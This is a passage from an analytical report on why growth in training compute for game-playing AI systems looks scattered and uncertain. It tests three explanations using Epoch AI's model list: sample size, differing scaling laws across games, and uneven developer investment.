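| The same, without Pluribus and Hanabi | 19 | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.99) | 4.9× |
| The same 21, without DQN and SmooCT | 19 | 0.30 (−0.17 to 0.76) | 2.0× |
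| Every system with a games label, 2013–2023 | 24 | 0.43 (0.14 to 0.72) | 2.7× |

With all 21 systems, the slope equals the 2022 estimate for vision, and the interval excludes zero. But this result depends on DQN and SmooCT, the two small systems at the start. From AlphaGo Fan onwards, the data are compatible with no growth. Including self-play in the compute estimates for the 2017 Go systems would lower the later slope further, since it would raise several early values by a factor of hundreds. Most of the growth in games therefore seems to have come in a single jump between 2014 and 2015, much as in speech.

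### AlphaGo and the frontier trend

Two Go systems were also large enough to change the apparent trend for the whole field. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including both lowers the estimate to 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.8 to 4.1. Over five years, the higher rate multiplies compute by about 1,300 and the lower rate by about 390.

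The two systems date from shortly before the bend in the trend line, and the 2024 analysis used the higher estimates for them. They pull the line up at the bend, which makes growth look faster beforehand and slower afterwards. A single straight line fitted from 2010 to 2024 gives growth of 5.3 times a year with or without them. The effect is also smaller if the trend line can jump as well as bend. Recent growth is then 4.4 times a year with the two systems and 4.8 without them.

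Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into simulated games, which made them unusual examples of machine learning. Excluding them is reasonable for forecasting language models but a poor choice for describing the largest training runs of 2017. The choice would matter much less under the current estimates, because AlphaGo Zero would rank fifth by compute at its release and AlphaGo Master tenth. Both would still count as frontier models, but neither would stand out from the others.

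Lyzhov's claim that growth in compute had stalled depends on the same estimates. Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

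GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as the current figure for AlphaGo Zero. That figure would make GNMT the largest model in Epoch AI's list at the end of 2017, and compute would have doubled between five and six times from GNMT to GPT-3. Lyzhov's result still holds for total compute, including practice games. It shows that one company had run a self-play experiment in 2017 so large that other developers took years to match it, but it is weak evidence of how fast typical models were growing.

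### Game-playing systems since 2022

No game system in Epoch AI's list has exceeded AlphaStar's compute since 2019. The three entries from 2022 and 2023 used less than Student of Games, and each used less than the one before: 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP for Gato, 7.1 × 10²⁰ for AlphaTensor and 2.2 × 10²⁰ for DreamerV3. The three systems had such different purposes that these figures hardly amount to a declining trend. Gato is a single network that also holds conversations and controls a robot arm, AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and DreamerV3 is a general learning method that DeepMind tested on many separate tasks.

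All three carry at least one other domain label, and the last system labelled only as games is Student of Games, from December 2021. As in vision, recent work combines domains. Developers have also moved towards agents that play many games. GOAT was trained on a large variety of generated games in 2021, and several newer agents play commercial video games using screen images as input.

Epoch AI's list ends in September 2025, shortly before the release of three prominent agents of this kind: ByteDance's Game-TARS, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 and Nvidia's NitroGen. It therefore has no compute estimates for them and cannot show whether a new trend has begun.

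Estimates for such agents would also need careful interpretation. SIMA 2 builds on Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, so under Epoch AI's rules its total would include Gemini's compute. Even Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 model, used 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sixteen times as much as AlphaStar. An agent built on a model of that size would set a clear record for games even if its developer used very little compute for game training, as PaLM-SayCan did in robotics.

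General language models can also play games, but Epoch AI does not label them as game systems. If it did, Grok 4 would now hold the record for training compute, with about 4,500 times as much as AlphaStar. The record would then have grown 4.4 times a year since 2019, close to the rate for frontier models because both trends would be based on the same models. A meaningful trend for games would require separate figures for game-specific training, like those Epoch AI compiled for ten robot models.

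## Whether too little data explains the games result

Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend in games and suggested sparse data as one reason. Smaller samples make growth rates predictably less certain, so we can estimate how much of the uncertainty in games comes from sample size.

### What makes a slope precise

The standard error of a fitted slope depends on three quantities:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\mathrm{SD}_t \times \sqrt{n}}$$

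Here σ is the residual scatter, the typical vertical distance between the systems and the trend line. On a logarithmic scale, a scatter of 1 OOM means a typical system used about ten times more or less compute than the line predicts. SD_t is the standard deviation of the publication dates, in years. If all the systems appeared within a year or two, lines with very different slopes would fit them about equally well. The number of systems is *n*.

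Nau (2014), in *Notes on linear regression analysis*, points out that four times as much data halves the standard error. More data reduces the error in measuring the scatter, not the scatter itself. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 8* (2015) derives the same formula and checks it with a simulation that adds random noise to a known line 10,000 times and refits the slope each time. The fitted slopes follow the predicted bell curve. The formula assumes that a straight line is the right model and that the errors are independent.

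### Applying the formula to the 2022 results

The standard errors calculated earlier from the published intervals are about 0.28 OOM a year for games and 0.056 for vision, a ratio of five. The games interval is rounded to one decimal place, so the true ratio could be between 4.6 and 5.5.

The study had 25 vision systems and 13 game systems. The smaller sample therefore accounts for only a factor of √(25/13), or 1.4, in the greater uncertainty of the games growth rate. The remaining factor of 3.6 must come from a narrower range of dates, wider scatter around the trend, or both.

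The start and end values of the trend lines allow a rough split between the effects of a shorter period and wider scatter. The games line rises by 5.7 OOM at 0.8 OOM a year, so it covers about seven years, while the vision line covers nearly twelve. If the dates are spread about equally evenly in both domains, the shorter period accounts for a factor of 1.6 and wider scatter for the remaining factor of 2.2. The table gives the same breakdown for language.

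| Games compared with | Ratio of standard errors | Due to fewer systems | Due to shorter period | Left for wider scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Language | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

These factors multiply, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the number of systems and the shorter period together explain about half of the difference in each comparison. Too little data therefore partly explains the 2022 result.

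The rest comes from much greater scatter in the games data. If the systems' dates are evenly spread, the standard errors imply a scatter of about 2.1 orders of magnitude for games and 0.9 for vision, so a typical game system was more than a factor of 100 above or below its trend line, compared with about a factor of 9 for a typical vision system.

### Systems the study left out

The full scatter in games was wider than this, because the 2022 fit excluded systems with unusually low compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues identified these systems by comparing each one with others published within a year and a half of it.

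According to the paper's text, this rule removed five of the 123 systems, but a chart of the outliers marks seven. The paper gives systems for poker, Hanabi and hide-and-seek as examples. If the study dropped one system for each, it left out 3 of 16 game systems, or about a fifth, compared with 4–6% of the whole dataset.

The rule compared each system with models from every domain, so a game system could count as an outlier because it was small next to image classifiers and language models, even if it was ordinary for its game. It removed only systems with low compute. The researchers deliberately kept the very large ones because they wanted to study models that pushed the limits. They chose the threshold to match outliers they had already picked by eye, so it gives no independent reason for leaving out the low-compute systems.

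Epoch AI's current list suggests how much such exclusions matter. Among its 21 systems labelled only as games, leaving out Pluribus and the Hanabi system lowers the scatter from 1.65 to 1.28 OOM and the standard error from 0.18 to 0.14 OOM a year. The slope also rises, because both systems are small and date from 2019, late in the period. If the exclusions in 2022 had a similar effect, they made growth in games look steadier and faster than it was.

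The games data are also scattered because they mix very large corporate projects with more modest work, according to a footnote in the 2022 study. Sevilla and colleagues put the largest models of the period two to three OOM above the ordinary trend. If half of the game systems belonged to each class, the gap alone would produce a scatter of 1.0 to 1.5 OOM. Combined with the 0.9 OOM found in vision, the scatter would be 1.4 to 1.8 OOM, which is most of the 2.1 in games. Collecting more systems of both kinds would make the average slope more precise but would not reduce this scatter.

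### What a larger sample changes

Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for the 2022 study. Its list of notable models now has compute estimates for 21 systems labelled only as games, compared with 13 in the 2022 fit. All 21 appeared before the study was published, so the sample has grown mainly because Epoch AI added older systems.

With 21 systems, the 95% interval for the slope is about a third narrower than in 2022. The larger sample alone would narrow it by about a fifth. The rest comes from different dates, revised compute estimates and a switch from a bootstrap to the regression formula for calculating the interval.

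However, a few systems have a large influence on the slope. Fifteen of the 21 date from 2017 to 2019 and provide little information about growth over a longer period. Four others, DQN and SmooCT at the start and GOAT and Student of Games at the end, account for two-thirds of the variance in dates. About one bootstrap resample in eight would leave out both DQN and SmooCT, and without them the slope halves. Influential early systems can therefore give the interval a long lower tail, like the one in the 2022 result. The simple formula does not account for this effect of a small sample.

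The next table compares games with vision and language in the same list, using models published up to January 2022 that have a single domain label. The last column shows the standard error each domain would have if it had as many models as games does and the same spread of dates.

| Domain | Systems | Slope in OOM a year (standard error) | Scatter in OOM | Standard deviation of dates in years | Standard error with games' sample size and dates |
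|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 64 | 0.53 (0.05) | 1.48 | 3.6 | 0.16 |
| Games | 21 | 0.60 (0.18) | 1.65 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Language | 119 | 0.67 (0.07) | 1.90 | 2.4 | 0.21 |

In this larger sample, game systems are slightly more scattered than vision models and less scattered than language models. The growth rate for games is less certain almost entirely because the sample has fewer game systems, and they cover a shorter period. This is much stronger evidence than the 2022 results that too little data explains the games result.

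The two datasets differ partly because the current list includes many small research models in vision and language. LSTM+NeuralCache, a language model from September 2018, used 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Google's BERT-Large, published the following month, used nearly 300,000 times as much. Small models like LSTM+NeuralCache have raised the scatter in language from an implied 1.1 orders of magnitude in 2022 to 1.9 now. The contrast between games and the other domains therefore depended considerably on which models the 2022 study included.

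How self-play is counted also matters, because the current compute estimates for the 2017 Go systems seem to leave out the games they played against themselves. For AlphaGo Zero, these games took about 460 times as much compute as the network updates. Applying that factor to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Master and AlphaZero raises the scatter in games to 2.0 orders of magnitude and the standard error to 0.22, which would make games slightly more scattered than language.

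Errors in the compute estimates are too small to explain the scatter. Epoch AI gives its "likely" estimates a tenfold error band, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOM. Even if every game system's estimate were this uncertain, the errors would account for only about 14% of the variance around the line. Removing them would lower the scatter from 1.65 to about 1.5 OOM.

The larger sample also gives longer estimated doubling times than the 2022 paper: 6.8 months instead of 6.0 for vision, 5.4 instead of 4.8 for language, and 6.1 instead of 4.5 for games. Sevilla and colleagues had predicted in that paper that adding smaller experiments would shorten the doubling time in recent years. Because the new intervals are wide, especially for games, the longer estimates are weak evidence that growth was actually slower.

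### A resampling test

A more direct test would check whether small samples from vision or language look as uncertain as games:

1. Draw 13 vision systems at random.
2. Fit a trend line and calculate a bootstrap interval by the method of the 2022 study.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the interval for the slope is at least 1.1 OOM a year wide, as it was for games.
4. Do the same for language.

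A sample of 13 is enough to explain the games result if intervals that wide are common, but if they are rare, games must differ in some other way.

A second version should also match the dates, for example by pairing each game system with a random vision system published within six months of it. Thirteen vision systems drawn from the whole period would usually cover more years than the game systems do, which would make the estimate of their trend more precise. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the dates.

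Researchers could run the test on both the original dataset and the current one. According to *Data on AI Models* (2025), Epoch AI provides the full database as a spreadsheet file that it updates daily. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to apply the same outlier rule to every domain and count self-play the same way for every game system.

For the 2022 data, the standard-error formula gives a rough forecast of 0.13 for 13 vision systems covering the same number of years as games, and 0.15 for 13 language systems. Both are about half the actual standard error of 0.28 for games, so samples like these would probably rarely give an interval as wide as the one for games.

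In the current list, the date-matched figures are higher, at about 0.20 for vision and 0.26 for language. If the scatter is roughly normal, about 4% of the vision samples and a third of the language samples would have a standard error of at least 0.28. The games result would therefore be unusual among the vision samples but ordinary among the language samples. These forecasts cannot replace the test, because they don't account for how a few systems at either end of the period can distort a bootstrap interval.

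The test would also need to account for related systems, since regression assumes independent errors, according to Nau. AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are successive systems from one DeepMind programme, and OpenAI Five appears twice. Counting each family once leaves 16 game systems instead of 21, which would raise the standard error by about 15%. The same adjustment should apply to vision and language, which also have families of related models.

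More data could eventually give a precise growth rate for games, but it would require an unrealistic number of systems. If the scatter and the spread of dates stayed the same, matching the precision of the 2022 vision estimate would take more than 200 game systems, about ten times as many as Epoch AI's list contains.

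## Whether different scaling laws explain the games result

Sevilla and colleagues also suggested that different games may in effect be separate domains, each with its own scaling law. This is plausible, since chess, poker and StarCraft II have little in common as learning problems, and the same amount of compute might produce far more skill in one than in another. But a scaling law only describes how performance changes with compute, so explaining a trend in training compute also requires assumptions about how developers choose how much to use.

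### What a scaling law measures

For language models, scaling laws usually describe a model's loss, which is high when it predicts the next token badly:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is training compute and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The coefficient *A* sets the level of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast loss falls. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), halving the removable part of a language model's loss takes about 90 times as much compute. That implies an α of log 2 / log 90, or about 0.15. Ten times as much compute cuts the removable loss by 30%, whether the developer starts from 10²⁰ FLOP or 10²⁴.

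In competitive games, researchers usually measure performance by Elo rating, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain how to convert ratings into a scaling law. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *k* Elo points, playing strength grows as *C*^α, with α = *k*/400. A system trained with compute *C*ᵢ can then expect to score

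$$E = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

per game against one trained with *C*ⱼ, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. At an α of 0.55, a system with ten times its opponent's compute scores 78%. At 1.3, it scores 95%.

### Returns to compute in different games

Hex is a board game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. It suits scaling experiments because enlarging the board makes the game harder. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared them with a program that plays these boards perfectly. Performance stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play.

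Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On Jones's fitted line, perfect play takes about 10¹¹ FLOP on the smallest board and 10¹⁶ on the largest, more than 100,000 times as much. So two games can give the same return on each tenfold increase in compute even when one takes far more compute to master. However, Jones fitted a single slope to all the boards, which assumes equal returns instead of testing for them. Still, fits to the small boards predicted results on the larger ones well, which would be unlikely if the slopes differed much.

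Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, which differ from each other more than two sizes of Hex board do. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and as many as 288 in Pentago. In both games, agents gained about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.55. In a third game, Oware, the exponent was only 0.37.

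The exponent for Hex is about 1.3, more than twice the exponent for Connect Four. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but they varied only the width of their networks, while Jones also varied depth. Neither study trained agents on the other's game, so the difference could come from either the networks or the games. Neumann and Gros also warn that tuning the training settings could change their exponents, and they consider the existence of a power law more important than the exact values.

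Their result for Oware is the least secure, because the largest agents played worse than smaller ones. They first attributed this to how the program encodes the board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same reversal in checkers and proposes a different cause. AlphaZero learns best the positions it meets most often. In Connect Four and Pentago those are early positions, but Oware and checkers games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are also very common. Larger networks improved on these endings and got worse at the more important early positions. This is direct evidence that the structure of a game can affect its scaling law. Still, agents with different training settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so the reversal is not a fixed property of the game.

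Video games are harder to study because scores need not rise smoothly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some ability, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring a system's performance as the minimum compute needed to match its score, and uses that measure to study how best to divide compute between a larger model and more practice. But this measure makes performance proportional to compute by definition, so we cannot use it to tell whether extra compute helps more in one game than in another.

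In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) measured returns to compute in single-player games by having agents play the same 1,024 levels, counting the higher score on each level as a win, and calculating Elo ratings from the results. A tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. These gains correspond to exponents of 0.60 and 0.56, close to those for Connect Four and Pentago. The agreement may be partly coincidental, since ratings based on separate attempts at a level differ from those based on direct contests.

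The fitted laws also became less accurate at larger scale. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, 100 times the most compute used in the fit, both agents scored about 80 points below the prediction. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, models of the recommended size gained 210 points in StarPilot but only 123 in Craftax, about half the gain the law implied.

In Craftax, a smaller model also overtook a larger one as compute rose from 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, but the larger model regained its lead by 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think that agents were giving up fighting, which they had learned first, for the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon. The new skill required little extra capacity because it replaced the old one, and the smaller model could train for longer with the same compute. They doubt that a single law covers all games and other environments in which systems learn from rewards.

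Language models trained by reinforcement learning show similar differences between tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two scaling laws, one in which performance rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and one in which it eventually levels off. Both fitted the data closely and predicted mathematics results well at up to twice the compute, but their predictions were less reliable for coding and planning.

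### Comparison with language and images

The exponents for playing strength have no direct equivalent in language, where researchers measure loss. A better comparison is how the best model size grows with the compute budget. If model size grows with an exponent of 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data.

| Game or domain | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent for strength | Exponent for best model size | Source |
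|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.3 | – | Jones |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 0.62 | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Neumann and Gros |
| Oware | 150 | 0.37 | 0.49 | Neumann and Gros |
| StarPilot | 241 | 0.60 | 0.44 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 0.43 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Dota 2, one against one | – | – | 0.76 | Hilton and colleagues |
| Language, earlier method | – | – | 0.73 | Cited by Hilton and colleagues |
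| Language, later method | – | – | 0.50 | Cited by Hilton and colleagues |
| Small images, earlier method | – | – | 0.65 | Cited by Hilton and colleagues |

The model-size exponents for games do not stand out from those for other domains. They range from 0.43 to 0.76, and the two estimates for language alone, 0.73 and a later, more careful 0.50, cover most of that range. Hilton and colleagues mention a conjecture that careful measurement would give about 0.5 in every domain, but consider their own results inconclusive. More recent experiments by Tong and colleagues imply 0.47 for text and 0.37 for images, so some difference between domains may be real.

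The coefficients differ much more than the exponents. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. They suggest this is because a Dota 2 player may wait a long time to find out whether an action helped. In the digit task, where rewards are immediate, they imitated this delay by having the learning algorithm credit each reward to actions further back in time. The amount of training needed rose roughly linearly with how far back the credit reached, and the exponent changed little.

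Coefficients also vary outside games. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found power laws with different coefficients for models that generate images, video and solutions to mathematics problems. They estimated that an image model required about 20 times as much training as a language model of the same size. Zhai and colleagues also found power laws for vision Transformers, and Generalist AI reports predictable improvement in its robot models, though neither result is on a scale comparable with Elo.

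### From returns to spending

Returns on compute determine how fast training compute grows only if developers aim for a particular rate of improvement. Suppose developers in two games both want to gain 200 Elo points a year from compute alone. Connect Four developers gain 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, so they need 0.9 OOM of growth a year. Hex developers gain 510 points, so they need only 0.4 OOM. But if both groups instead spend a budget that grows by 0.6 OOM a year, their training compute grows at the same rate, and they gain about 130 points a year in Connect Four and 310 in Hex.

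Higher returns to compute could either slow or speed up growth in training compute, because they reduce the compute needed for a given improvement but also make each additional dollar of compute more worthwhile.

Coefficients explain the scattered data better. If developers stop once they have beaten the best human players, each system's training compute reflects how hard its game is to master. The Hex results show that this difficulty can vary by far more than the hundredfold scatter implied by the 2022 games data. But differences in difficulty alone would still leave a trend within each game. That trend would disappear from the pooled data only if developers also switched between easy and hard games in a way that cancelled it out.

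This account also assumes that developers keep using similar methods and put most of their effort into training. A scaling law holds the training method constant, but successive Go systems used more efficient methods. Developers can also make a player stronger without further training by using more compute during play. In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute during play for the same playing strength. A chess model in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on a scale based on games against the chess program Stockfish.

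The best-known systems also may not have used their training compute in the way a scaling law implies is optimal. Neumann and Gros calculate that if their law applies to Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. DeepMind may have had good reason to use smaller networks, since they choose moves faster, but this mismatch makes the laws a poor guide to what developers do.

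The scaling-law coefficients for vision and language differ by a factor of about 20, yet the 2022 study found clear growth in both domains, at rates too similar to tell apart statistically. Different scaling laws therefore don't prevent a trend by themselves. If they matter in games, it must be because the "games" category combines systems with different scaling laws in proportions that change over time.

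### How a changing mix of games can hide growth

In a hypothetical example, training compute grows tenfold every two years for both a strategy game and a card game, but the strategy game always needs 1,000 times as much. Researchers publish three systems in each of three years and gradually shift from the strategy game to the card game.

| Year | Strategy-game systems | Card-game systems | Average of log₁₀ compute |
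|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Three at 10²⁰ FLOP | None | 20 |
| 2017 | Two at 10²¹ FLOP | One at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 20 |
| 2019 | One at 10²² FLOP | Two at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20 |

A line fitted to all nine systems is exactly flat, even though compute grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in each game. This is the reverse of the earlier example with speech models and image generators, where the pooled data showed growth that neither domain had.

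The remedy is to fit one growth rate but give each game its own level:

$$\log_{10} C = a_g + s\,t$$

Here *a*_g is the level for game *g* and *s* is the shared slope. In the invented example, giving each game its own level recovers the slope of 0.5 exactly and leaves no scatter. If a changing mix of games explains the 2022 result, separating real games in this way should also show steadier growth and much less scatter.

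### Compute within Go, Atari and poker

Epoch AI's list has enough systems for a rough check. It does not include which game each system plays, so the groups below are based on the systems' own descriptions.

| Series | Systems | Period | Slope in OOM a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, from AlphaGo Fan to KataGo | 6 | 2015–2019 | −0.40 (−0.86 to 0.06) |
| Atari, from DQN to DreamerV3 | 5 | 2013–2023 | 0.57 (0.02 to 1.12) |
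| Atari without DQN | 4 | 2018–2023 | 0.18 (−0.75 to 1.11) |
| Poker, from SmooCT to Pluribus | 4 | 2014–2019 | 0.11 (−2.7 to 2.9) |

Go has the best series, and its compute fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. That slope is unreliable because the figures for the three 2017 systems seem to leave out self-play, and adding it brings the slope to about zero. KataGo's figure also looks too low to include self-play. If that compute were spread over a week on several dozen chips, each chip would have run more slowly than the peak speed of the chips that trained AlexNet in 2012. Correcting KataGo's figure as well would make the slope positive. Even then, growth would not be steady, because compute for Go peaked in 2016 on the listed figures, or in 2017 with self-play included, and KataGo used less than either peak.

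Atari's slope of 0.57 is close to the 0.60 for vision in the 2022 study, but it depends on the jump of nearly five orders of magnitude between DQN in 2013 and IMPALA in 2018. Compute rose by a factor of only 1.3 from IMPALA to DreamerV3, five years later. The one much larger system in between, Gato, also learned language and robotics, so not all of its compute went into games. Atari is also a collection of quite different video games, and some systems learn them one at a time while others learn many together.

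Compute for poker fell back to its 2014 level with Pluribus, even though Pluribus plays against five opponents and Libratus against only one. In Dota 2, by contrast, OpenAI used about 110 times as much compute for teams of five as for one-on-one play. A more complex version of a game therefore does not always need more compute, at least when developers also change their methods.

Fitting the series together tests the composition effect directly. There are 16 Go, poker, Dota 2 and Atari systems whose only domain label is games, counting MuZero as a Go system. A single line through all of them has a slope of 0.54 OOM a year (interval 0.02 to 1.07) and scatter of 1.75 OOM. When each game has its own intercept but all share one slope, the slope falls to 0.24 OOM a year (interval −0.30 to 0.77), and the scatter falls only to 1.51 OOM.

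Separating the games makes growth look slower, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The earliest systems played games that needed little compute and the latest ones played Dota 2, so the changing mix seems to have created some of the growth in the pooled data instead of hiding it. Most of the scatter also lies within individual games, and differences in level as large as those between the four games would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

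The result holds up under some changes to the data. Counting MuZero as an Atari system raises the slope within games to 0.36, but the interval still includes zero. Leaving out DQN lowers the slope to −0.03. Adding self-play to all the Go systems that seem to lack it raises the slopes both with and without separate levels. Under rough assumptions, the slope within games is still the lower of the two.

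Even so, the test covers only 16 systems, and the intervals are wide enough to include both no growth and growth as fast as in vision. It also leaves out games with only one system, such as StarCraft II, and counts versions of a game with different numbers of players as one game. Within those limits, it shows no evidence of a common trend once the games are separated.

### The ceiling on returns

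Some games have a best possible result, which most other domains lack. Neumann and Gros found that Elo ratings in Connect Four rose steadily with model size until the agents came within ten points of a perfect player, and then stopped rising. Jones trained an agent to play perfectly on a 9×9 Hex board in less than three hours on a single graphics card. Developers then have no reason to train a larger system for the game, so the training compute series for any solved game must end.

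Nobody has solved chess or Go in this sense, and a system can keep improving long after it surpasses every human. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had 3,652 points on a computer chess rating list in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source system based on AlphaZero, had 3,444. With a 208-point lead, Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela.

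Fogelson and colleagues point out that results against humans do have a ceiling, because a system cannot win more than 100% of its games. Suppose that a program is 800 Elo points stronger than the best human and expects to score 99% against them. Ten times as much training compute would add 220 points and raise that score to 99.7%. The new version would score 78% against the old one, but a developer who only wanted to beat the human champion would gain almost nothing. Fogelson and colleagues argue that whether developers have a lasting incentive to invest in compute depends on which of these measures they value.

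DeepMind kept working on Go after AlphaGo Lee beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. The following year, AlphaGo Zero used about 160 times AlphaGo Lee's listed compute, if its practice games are counted. DeepMind still had something new to demonstrate, which was that a program could learn Go without any human games. The ceiling on wins against humans may therefore have reduced the incentive to scale, but it did not immediately limit compute.

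Ceilings also occur outside games. Standalone image classifiers stopped growing soon after accuracy on ImageNet levelled off. Vision still has a clear trend in the 2022 study, probably because the study's data end at about that time. In Go, the best systems passed human players only months after the first entry in the series, leaving little time for a trend to form.

A ceiling on returns can explain why compute stops rising in a game, but not why it falls, as it did between Libratus and Pluribus. Developers must have found ways to reach a similar level of play with less compute. The ceiling also applies to one game at a time, so developers who have mastered Go can still use more compute on a game they have not mastered.

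## Whether less sustained effort explains the games result

Sevilla and colleagues' third explanation is that the field may not have been "systematically pushing forward" in games as much as in other domains. They give it half a sentence, so it could mean several things. Developers might have spent less money on games, or spent it in bursts separated by long gaps. It could also mean that game-playing systems improved more slowly, but they did not, and slower improvement would not follow from lower or less regular spending.

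### Progress in playing ability

DQN learned to play Atari games in 2013. Less than six years later, in April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 in two consecutive games. According to OpenAI (2019), the winning version also won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost to professionals the previous August. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1,200 Elo points, and the winning version had used eight times as much training compute. The gain was probably smaller than this, because the matches between the two versions used a newer release of Dota 2 than the older version had trained on.

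AI progress in StarCraft II was about as fast. In October 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, said in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* that he had expected this to take perhaps another couple of years.

### What the largest projects cost

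Sevilla and colleagues collected rough cost estimates for three systems. The last column shows the price per operation that each estimate implies, with AlphaGo Zero's practice games included.

| System | Estimated cost | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $35 million | 1.6–3 × 10²³ | $120–220 |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | $12 million | 1.1 × 10²³ | $110 |
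| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | 3.1 × 10²³ | $15 |

At face value, AlphaGo Zero cost nearly eight times as much as GPT-3, but the estimates for games imply a price per operation seven to fifteen times higher. Better chips explain only part of that difference. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) assumes that chip performance per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude each year, which amounts to a factor of 2.3 between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. The rest could come from rental margins, idle chips or errors in the estimates.

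The $35 million figure appears to come from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a blog post that uses rental prices for Google's chips. The post describes the figure as a rough estimate of what an outsider would pay to repeat the experiment. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices are, on average, about twice those based on owned hardware. Halving the estimate gives about $17 million for AlphaGo Zero, compared with $4 million for the hardware OpenAI used to develop GPT-3, including experiments. At GPT-3's price per operation, however, AlphaGo Zero would have cost $2–4 million and AlphaStar $1.6 million.

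These figures are too rough to rank the projects, but they don't suggest that the leading game projects were short of money before 2020. Games fell far behind afterwards, and no later game system in Epoch AI's list has matched AlphaStar's compute. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) puts growth at about 3.2 times a year for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Even at the lower rate, a developer who wanted to keep pace with the frontier after AlphaStar would have had to spend about 150 times as much by July 2025.

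This decline in spending came too late to explain much of the 2022 result. Of the 21 systems labelled only as games in the current list, 19 date from before 2020, so a lack of money after that year began cannot have caused the scatter among those 19.

### Why the projects ended

Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity may have justified the cost of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, while OpenAI could recover GPT-3's cost by selling access to it. A company that sells access to a model can often earn more from a better one, so it has a reason to keep scaling. Publicity comes mostly from the first victory over human champions, so a developer who wants more of it has to choose another game. Sevilla and colleagues note that they lack the inside knowledge to tell whether the companies reasoned this way.

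The companies' statements are partly consistent with this account. In May 2017, AlphaGo played the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie. Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced that month, in *AlphaGo's next move*, that the event would be AlphaGo's last. They called it the "highest possible pinnacle" for AlphaGo as a competitor and said the team would now develop general algorithms to help scientists find new medicines and materials.

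DeepMind did turn to science, but this took much less compute. AlphaFold 2 used about 1/37 of AlphaStar's total. DeepMind also didn't leave games in 2017. It published AlphaGo Zero five months after the announcement, and Epoch AI lists eleven later DeepMind systems under games, not counting AlphaGo Master, which had already played in public.

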